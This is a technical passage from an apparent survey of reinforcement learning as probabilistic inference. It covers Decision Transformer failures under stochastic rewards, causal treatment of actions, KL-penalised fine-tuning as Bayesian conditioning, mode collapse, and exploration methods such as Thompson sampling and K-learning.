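$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

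This is exact conditioning with $\pi_0$ as the action prior. The selection is hard, because only runs with a return of exactly $g$ count.

Suppose such a system trains on the 1,000 Safe and Risky runs. If the user asks for a return of 0, the system always chooses Risky, because no Safe run returned 0, and its average return is −5. If the user asks for −1, it always chooses Safe. The user therefore has to know in advance what the best policy earns in order to get that policy.

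### Experiments with luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests this failure. Its simplest task has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The only gamble that can give 1 does so half the time and averages −2.5. Among runs that returned 1, a third therefore took this gamble and two thirds took the safe action. A policy that copies those runs averages $\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times1=-0.17$, however much data it learns from.

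They also built two harder tasks. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a policy that always played there. In a simplified version of the tile game 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes a 128 tile. They compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates values, and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible average is 1 in every task.

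| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for the Decision Transformer is doubtful because Paster and colleagues report its best average as 0.2 elsewhere in the paper. The other two tasks show the expected pattern more clearly. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. Earlier benchmarks mostly hid the problem because their environments were deterministic or nearly so.

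### When no target works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case in which every target return leads to a poor policy. One action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.01. (They use a general small number where this example has 0.01.) The people who produced the data chose the good action only 1% of the time. In 10,000 runs, the expected counts are:

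| Action | Runs | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

When asked for a reward of 1, the system chooses each action half the time, because lucky runs of the bad action are as common in the data as ordinary runs of the good one. Its average reward is then 0.5, which is much higher than the 0.02 in the data but well below the 0.99 it would average by always choosing the good action. When asked for a reward of 0, it almost always chooses the bad action.

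They also proved a general limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, $\alpha$ the smallest share of runs with the requested return from any starting state, and $H$ the number of steps. If the target falls by each reward received, the policy's expected return is below the requested return by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

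In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.0198 and $H$ is 1, so the bound is 0.525, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The formula shows why an almost deterministic environment isn't necessarily safe. If a high return is itself rare, rare luck can still account for much of the data at that return.

With no randomness, asking for the best possible return gives the best policy if the data contain it, but they may not. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task of $H$ steps in which finding a useful target takes about $10^{H/2}$ runs, or ten billion for 20 steps. In one experiment, a point had to cross a ring of penalties to reach a goal. The recorded random walks usually lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned systems never learned to earn a positive return. All the experiments had deterministic dynamics, so they are evidence about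 missing data, not chance.

Upside-down reinforcement learning can also collect new runs with its latest policy and train again. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that this doesn't lead to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) estimates how the limiting policies depend on the transition probabilities.

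Asking for any return above a threshold is less demanding than asking for an exact return, but a high threshold still favours actions that can succeed by luck. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One reliably returns about 0.9, while the rest average 0.5 and often return close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable action and work better than conditioning on the faithful linear label. Very high thresholds favour the volatile actions and make the policy worse than choosing at random.

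### Repairs and recent work

Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves its target exactly when conditioning on the target leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. A return of 0 in the Safe and Risky gamble fails this test, because it makes the lucky outcome certain. ESPER replaces the return with a quantity that is meant to pass:

1. One neural network sorts the recorded runs into groups. Training rewards groupings that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help to predict the environment's next state.
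2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

In the Safe and Risky gamble, the ideal groups would be "all Safe runs" and "all Risky runs", with averages of −1 and −5. Asking for the highest available average gives Safe. This is close to what the filing clerk had to do to reproduce Levine's repair, except that ESPER estimates the averages from data. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the grouping it finds.

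*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions only on what the agent controls. Its method beat ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments, but it still had trouble combining good parts of different runs, which methods based on the Bellman equation can do.

Other researchers have reintroduced value estimates. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) cites versions of the Decision Transformer that use a critic, or that condition on an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. Because these estimates average over outcomes, one lucky run doesn't make a decision look good, but computing them makes the method more complicated than the original.

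Work on the method continues. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) found that feeding the model the whole history of target returns is unnecessary and worsens performance. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions on several returns at once. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews variants that condition on future states, demonstrations or learned descriptions of the task. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still conditions on Levine's assumed event, using the recorded behaviour as the action prior, and cautions that the resulting policy is best only relative to what the data cover.

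Luck in the transitions isn't a problem when a language model writes an answer on its own, because each word or word fragment it chooses simply joins the text. As Russo notes, a model that imitates successful answers exactly will then produce them with the same frequencies as in the filtered data.

### Actions as evidence and as interventions

A program can make a different error when it learns from someone who knew more than it does. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program that sees only the expert's choices and the results learns that the expert chooses each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

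These are correct predictions about the expert. But if the program picks a box itself by sampling from them, it will predict a prize with certainty, when the true probability is ½. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it, whereas the location has no effect on the program's choice.

The remedy is to treat the program's own action as an *intervention*, written do($a$), which removes the arrows into the action from the causal graph. With $\theta$ for the hidden fact and $o$ for the observed result, the two ways of updating are

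$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence from the action, but the program still learns from the result. If it finds a frog, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the other box.

Ortega and colleagues tried both formulas on five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the imitator treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the choice multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to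 0.33 after a loss. If the imitator instead treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 0.08.

In the three sample runs of 20 rounds printed for each method, the imitator that conditioned on its actions twice settled on a wrong machine. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs. This is a small sample, but the calculation explains the difference.

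They extend the argument to goals. The desired return is also something the user sets, so treating it as an observation gives false evidence about hidden facts. In the Safe and Risky gamble, the false evidence comes entirely from assuming success. The coin doesn't affect the choice of action, so changing "Risky" to "do(Risky)" makes no difference, and the lucky outcome still has probability 0.99995 given success. In the box problem, the action gives false evidence even when nobody assumes success. A return-conditioned system that learns from experts with private information can make both mistakes.

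Language models can face the same problem, since they predict their next words partly from the ones they have already written. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses what is on the menu and then treats its guess as evidence, even after a customer corrects it. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation reveals the relevant facts.

In their proposed training method, the program chooses an action and the expert then says what they would have done. The program learns to predict the expert's answer, while its own action stays in the history as an intervention. The expert must be available during training. With recordings alone, the program may choose an action that the expert didn't take, and the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording where the expert did take that action doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have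 been different there. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021 and argued that solving it requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

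## Training as repeated selection of samples by reward

Most reinforcement learning selects samples repeatedly, whereas a Decision Transformer selects once from existing recordings. In each cycle, the current policy produces samples, a program or a person scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely in the next batch.

### Imitating one's own successes

Engineers can train a language model on mathematics problems by using a program to mark each answer right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends such *verifiable* rewards wherever the task allows them. The alternative is to score answers with a second model that predicts human preferences, but the language model can learn to exploit the second model's errors. In *filtered fine-tuning*, engineers sample many answers, discard the wrong ones, train the model to imitate the rest,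 and repeat.

Nothing in this recipe explicitly maximises reward, but its first step goes in the same direction as an algorithm that does. Let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $x$, and let $r(x)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of success is $J(\theta)=\sum_x\pi_\theta(x)\,r(x)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the direction in which it rises fastest is

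$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*, which many algorithms estimate from samples. Imitation instead raises the average log-probability of the answers that survived the filter. A right answer makes up a share $\pi_\theta(x)/J$ of the survivors, so the imitation step is

$$\sum_x\frac{\pi_\theta(x)\,r(x)}{J}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)=\frac{\nabla J}{J}=\nabla\log J$$

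The two steps differ only in length. At a success rate of 1%, the imitation step is 100 times as long.

Fine-tuning on right answers matches the policy gradient only while the samples come from the current model. If engineers keep training on the same batch, the model moves towards the right answers in that batch, whereas the policy gradient requires new samples. The match also depends on how engineers combine problems. If they pool all the right answers, easy problems supply most of the data, and the step still follows the gradient of the average success rate. If they keep the same number of right answers for each problem, the step follows the gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the success rates, so raising one problem's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%.

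### Weights instead of a filter

Rewards with more than two values can act as weights. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a method that Hinton had proposed in 1989, the *relative payoff procedure*. For a single choice among actions with non-negative rewards, it multiplies each action's probability by its average reward and rescales:

$$\pi'(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,r(a)}{\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)}$$

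The procedure can change the policy drastically in one round, which usually makes a policy worse. Dayan and Hinton showed conditions under which the mean return is nevertheless guaranteed to increase. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. For a single choice, a line of algebra proves the result. The new average reward is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, which exceeds the old one by $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\mathbb{E}[r]$, and a variance is never negative.

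*Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalised this approach for robots, whose actions are continuous. The method fits a policy to the robot's own trials by regression, giving more weight to trials with higher rewards. Suppose a robot pushes an object with forces of 2, 4 and 6 newtons, and these trials get weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The weighted average, 4.3 newtons, becomes the centre of its next round of pushes.

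### How the weight determines the attitude to risk

In the gamble between Safe (always −1) and Risky (0 or −10 with equal probability), training can favour either action, depending on how it turns rewards into weights. Weighting by exp(reward) multiplies the odds of Risky by 1.36 (0.50002/0.368) in every round. A weight that is linear in reward raises the odds of Safe instead. Weights can't be negative, so the linear rows of the table use reward plus a constant.

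| Weight | Average for Safe | Average for Risky | Odds after ten rounds, from even | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(reward) | 0.368 | 0.500 | 21.5 to 1 for Risky | −4.82 |
| reward + 10 | 9 | 5 | 357 to 1 for Safe | −1.01 |
| reward + 100 | 99 | 95 | 1.5 to 1 for Safe | −2.59 |

With linear weights, adding a constant to every reward changes the speed of learning but not its direction. The policy gradient is also linear in reward, but adding a constant doesn't change it on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and the extra terms cancel. Many algorithms therefore subtract a batch's average score from each sample's score to make the estimates less noisy. Levine's maximum-entropy version of the policy gradient also subtracts each action's log-probability from its reward.

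A single round of exponential weighting at a temperature of 0.1 favours Risky by odds of about 11,000 to 1. Ten rounds favour it much less, because the coin is tossed again in each round, and Risky needs ten lucky tosses to gain the weight that the single round gives it for one.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Filtered imitation and the policy gradient take the same first step but can end up with different policies. Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle. Steering at −1 (left) or +1 (right) works well, and steering at 0 hits the obstacle. The steering values from successful runs form two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the robot's policy can only be a single bell curve. No such policy can match this two-peaked target, so the best approximation depends on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence.

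| Policy | Divergence, target first | Divergence, policy first |
|---|---|---|
| wide curve centred on 0 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| narrow curve centred on +1 | 99.3 | 0.7 |

When the target comes first, the penalty is large if a policy misses anything that successful runs do. The best fit has the same mean and spread as the target, so it is centred on the obstacle and steers within 0.5 of it 38% of the time. When the policy comes first, the penalty is for doing things that successful runs don't do, so the best fit covers only one side of the obstacle.

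Training on a fixed batch of successes until the fit stops improving minimises the divergence KL(target ‖ policy). Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty minimises KL(policy ‖ target) instead. If the policy could form both of the target's peaks, it would match the target exactly under either objective.

### Bayes' rule and natural selection

Biologists use the *replicator equation* to model natural selection. If a type makes up a share $x_i$ of a population and has fitness $f_i$, meaning its average number of descendants, its share in the next generation is

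$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,f_i}{\sum_j x_j\,f_j}$$

The relative payoff procedure and Bayes' rule also have this form. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match with Bayes' rule.

| Bayes' rule | Natural selection | Reward-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
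| prior probability of a hypothesis | share of a type | probability of an action |
| likelihood of the evidence | fitness | average weight |
| overall probability of the evidence | mean fitness | mean weight |
| posterior probability | share in the next generation | probability after the update |

Bayes' rule is the special case of selection in which fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is, since a likelihood doesn't depend on the prior. In general, fitness can depend on this. For example, a rare colour can protect a moth because birds haven't learned to look for it. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. Over many rounds, it moves the population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness and reduces diversity.

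Iacovacci (2026) notes in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that many processes with proportional growth obey the replicator equation without being inferences about anything, and that the match with Bayesian updating holds only for infinite populations without mutation. Selection alone can't produce a type that is absent, since zero times any fitness is zero, but mutation can. Iacovacci cites *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) for the result that selection with mutation can't be written as a Bayesian update.

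Iacovacci also splits the change in mean fitness between generations into two terms. The first is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is exactly the improvement from the relative payoff procedure. The second is the average effect of mutations, weighted by the parents' fitness. Reward-weighted training has no mutation term if the policy is a table of probabilities, but the comparison is less simple for neural networks.

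### Why neural networks don't follow the replicator equation

A network typically computes a score for each action, exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the policy gradient for such a policy with the replicator equation. In the simplest case, with one situation and a separate score $y(a)$ for each action, the scores change at these rates:

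$$\text{replicator: } r(a)-\bar r\qquad\qquad\text{policy gradient: } \pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The extra factor $\pi(a)$ makes the policy gradient raise the probability of rare actions slowly. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, and the only alternative has a reward of 0. The first action's probability reaches 50% after 4.6 units of training time under the replicator equation, but takes 54 under the policy gradient with the same step size.

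Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the drawback in a game where a player tries to match an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that, and the player has a third option that always loses. A policy-gradient learner took so long to switch to tails that its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. For a learner that followed a discrete form of the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant. A one-line change to the policy-gradient algorithm removes the extra factor.

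Even with that change, a network still differs from a table because it has no separate entry for each situation. Suppose engineers reward a chatbot for citing sources in answers to medical questions, and legal questions never come up in training. A table would leave the legal answers unchanged, but updating a network changes parameters that also produce legal answers. If a single parameter set the odds of citing sources in both, raising the medical rate from 1% to 60% could do the same to the legal rate, even though training selected no legal answers. How far a change spreads depends on the network and its earlier training. The weights on the samples don't determine it, which is one reason a list of rewarded samples is a poor guide to what a trained model will do in other situations.

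### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed what this objective aims for. Define a target distribution

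$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Applying Bayes' rule to the starting model, with exp(reward/β) as the likelihood, therefore gives the best policy. This is Levine's model with the starting model as the action prior, β as the temperature, and one optimality variable for the whole text.

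Korbak and colleagues give an example in which the imagined event is almost a real one. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the target is the distribution of the starting model's texts after a filter that passes each text with that probability.

If one behaviour has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the target distribution multiplies that behaviour's starting odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 148 when β is 0.2.

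| Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models usually give every text some probability, but at a β of 0.2 a text with a starting probability of 10⁻²⁰ rises only to about 10⁻¹⁸.

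*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories. The result applies directly if the model's choices alone determine the trajectory. If the trajectory also includes random events, such as unpredictable replies from another program, the target overstates the probability of favourable ones, just as exact conditioning did for the coin in the Risky gamble.

### Is the penalty a principle or a convenience?

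Korbak and colleagues argue that the inference makes this training work. Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, shows samples from a model that got a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the model ended up repeating it as often as it could. Korbak and colleagues also point to methods that approach a similar target through the opposite KL divergence. These methods are not reinforcement learning, but they work about as well.

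Commenters on the post disagreed about what this implies. One held that a model should usually pick the single output that looks best, and that anyone who wants variety should reward it. This commenter called staying close to the starting model "more of a hack", useful because it keeps the policy exploring and gives the reward model time to keep up. Another replied that human feedback may never be good enough to optimise without limit, so it is valuable to know that the trained model is a conditioned version of the original. Korbak answered that it depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. That seems right to us. Both sides accept the formula, so algebra can't settle their disagreement.

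Practical experience gives the sceptics some support. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the Bayesian reading seriously but notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. In the experiments it cites, a penalty raises the reward model's score at the same distance but does not improve what the score is supposed to measure.

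Korbak and colleagues also note that their account had not explained why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does produce this pattern in one simple case, where the rewards of the starting model's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The target then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relationship holds across the best policies for different values of $\beta$, and a single training run need not pass through those policies.

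### Loss of diversity

Dymetman (2026) examines right-or-wrong rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly scores 1, whether it gives one right answer or many. With a penalty, lowering β towards zero brings the target closer to the *filtered model*, which is the starting model conditioned on being right, so soft selection approaches the hard selection of filtered fine-tuning. Among all policies that never make a mistake, the filtered model is the closest to the starting model.

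A network that can't represent the target may go somewhere else entirely. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them right:

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| candidate A | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.93 |
| candidate B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 |

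Candidate A is close to the filtered model but makes a few mistakes. Candidate B gives one answer nearly all the time. When β is below about 0.064, B scores higher than A on the objective because its higher success rate outweighs the penalty for losing variety. Lowering β to get closer to the filtered model may therefore produce a model that is further from it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to the target itself. For any two texts, the formula gives

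$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 between two answers changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 22,000. When the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same for any β, so an answer that was nine times as common as another remains nine times as common.

Their remedy adds a bonus to good answers that the starting model rarely gives. With a β of 0.2, a bonus of 0.44 (0.2 × log 9) would make the two answers equally common. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the bonus increased diversity without lowering quality.

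*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-return objective, which the KL penalty counteracts but leaves in place. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead suggest replacing the usual KL divergence with other measures of distance.

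The extra factor in the policy gradient can make the loss worse than the target implies. Suppose two right answers start at 9% and 1%, and all wrong answers form a single option with 90%. Conditioning on success would raise the right answers to 90% and 10%. Under the policy gradient without a penalty, the score of the common answer at first rises nine times as fast as that of the rare one. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the common answer has 98.6% and the rare one has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, although it earned full reward every time the model gave it.

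### Does training only reweight existing abilities?

If training came close to Bayesian conditioning on whole answers, it would make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do and would rarely give it new abilities. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k with hundreds of attempts comes closer to measuring whether it can solve the problem at all.

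Suppose a starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%.

Several groups have found this pattern in real models. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the study found that training often improved pass@1 but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. Li and colleagues likewise describe pass@k frequently falling while pass@1 rises, often along with a loss of earlier skills.

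These results fit the idea that training depends on what the starting model already produces, and people often cite them as evidence that reinforcement learning merely reweights. But conditioning can't explain why pass@k falls below the starting model's. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target $\pi^*$ raises the probability of every right answer to every problem that the model sometimes gets wrong, so pass@k should rise for every $k$. The losses must come from how training approaches the target. For example, training may promote rare answers slowly, or changes may spread from one problem to another.

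A failure to gain at large $k$ has a simpler explanation. An algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem learns nothing if all of them fail, because no attempt scores above the average. The hardest problems, where a model most needs new methods, therefore provide no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that training needs some outside structure before reward becomes informative on such problems. A curriculum is one such structure, since learning to solve easier problems can help the model solve harder ones.

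*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can create abilities. It presents theory and experiments in which a model improves at simple subtasks it can already sometimes solve, then combines them into chains of reasoning that the starting model did not produce. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently, it finds the whole solution on average once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic number of samples would include a success to reward. But if training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time.

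Every step in this example was reweighting, but the result is a new ability by any practical standard. The model has to use what it learned from short problems in long ones, so the ability depends on changes spreading between situations, which the replicator equation leaves out. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. Training on a fixed set of problems, with a reward only for the final answer, can do little where every attempt fails, but training that also rewards success on the parts can go well beyond what the starting model would produce in any feasible number of attempts.

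## Assumed optimality compared with learning from observed rewards

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy tries. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent therefore has to use the rewards it has received so far to judge which untried actions are worth trying. Assuming success provides no evidence about this, because the assumption is the same in every environment. Observed rewards can also be evidence about what the agent is supposed to achieve.

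| | Taken as given | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming success | the reward function, the dynamics, and success at every step | which actions would have gone with success |
| Learning about an environment | the rewards and states seen so far | how rewards and next states depend on actions |
| Learning about an objective | the reward signals seen so far, and how signals relate to the objective | what is worth achieving |

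### One unknown action

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the probabilities in Levine's model are not the probabilities that each action is best. Their simplest example has 100 actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and 98 others always give 0.9. The last also gives the same reward every time, but the agent doesn't know whether it is +2 or −2 and considers both equally likely. Trying that action once would reveal its reward.

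The unknown action has an expected reward of 0. At a temperature of 1, Levine's repaired policy gives it a weight of $e^0=1$, against $e^1=2.72$ for the action that pays 1 and $e^{0.9}=2.46$ for each of the others. Dividing by the total gives the last column:

| Action | Reward | Probability that it is best | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| unknown | +2 or −2 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
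| the other 98 together | 0.9 each | 0 | 0.985 |

Under the policy, 98.5% of choices are actions that the agent knows are not the best. The agent has only a 34% chance of trying the unknown action at least once in 100 rounds.

Changing the temperature doesn't help much, because the same number controls both how often the agent tries things and how well it uses what it finds:

| Temperature | Chance of choosing the unknown action | Chance of choosing it once the agent knows that it pays 2 |
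|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 99.8% |

At a low temperature, the agent would use the discovery well but almost never makes it. At a high temperature, its chance of making the discovery approaches one in 100, the same as choosing at random.

### Thompson sampling

The ideal agent would plan over everything it might learn. With 100 rounds to play, trying the unknown action once and then choosing the best action gives an expected total reward of 148.5, compared with 100 for always choosing the safe action. The ideal plan is easy to find in this example but impractical to compute in most environments, because the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks.

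*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, requires less computation. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from this distribution, finds the best policy for it, and follows that policy for the whole episode. It then updates the distribution using what it observed. In the example, the agent has a probability of ½ of drawing the environment where the unknown action gives a reward of 2, so it tries that action with probability ½ in each round until it knows which environment it is in.

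*Regret*, the usual measure of what an agent loses by having to learn, is its total shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. If the unknown action gives a reward of −2, trying it once adds 3 to the regret. If it gives 2, each round of playing safe adds 1, and a Thompson sampler plays safe once on average before trying it. Its average regret is therefore (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The ideal agent tries the unknown action immediately and has an average regret of 1.5. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the regret of soft Q-learning grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

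Another test of the methods used DeepSea, a grid where an agent starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by going right every time. In a grid with 20 rows, random moves would succeed about once in a million episodes, and the agent would learn from the penalties to go left. Soft Q-learning needed exponentially more episodes as the grid grew, while Thompson sampling did not. The same happened when neural networks replaced tables, with disagreement among 20 networks trained in parallel used to estimate uncertainty.

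On a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning was much worse where exploration mattered. It was also worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to using a temperature they had tuned for DeepSea.

### Optimism about the unknown

One repair puts the agent's ignorance into the exponential. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, introduced *K-learning*, which for a single choice values an action $a$ at

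$$K(a)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(a)/\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the temperature and the average is over the agent's beliefs about the action's reward. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(K(a)/\alpha)$. K-learning also sets the temperature, by minimising an upper bound on the expected reward of the best action. In the example with 100 actions, this gives a temperature of about 0.14. The unknown action has a value of 1.90, and the agent tries it 92% of the time. Once the agent knows that action's reward, the temperature drops to zero and the agent always takes the best action.

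The same formula made the Risky gamble look attractive under exact conditioning. For a single choice, exact conditioning would give the same policy as K-learning if Levine's graph included the unknown reward as a chance event. Levine's repair removes the formula's optimism about uncertain rewards, so the agent has no reason to investigate them.

Whether optimism is useful depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose that Risky either always gives a reward of 0 or always gives −10, and the agent doesn't know which. Over 100 rounds, always choosing Safe gives −100. Trying Risky once and then choosing accordingly gives 0 or −109, an average of −54.5 if the two cases are equally likely. If a new coin toss decides each reward instead, each try of Risky gives −5 on average and doesn't help predict the next. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, because data can reduce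 it, and the second *aleatoric*, because it remains however much data the agent collects.

With several steps, K-learning is optimistic only about epistemic uncertainty. It takes a plain average over next states, as Levine's repair does, and adds a bonus to the expected reward:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha\,n(s,a)}$$

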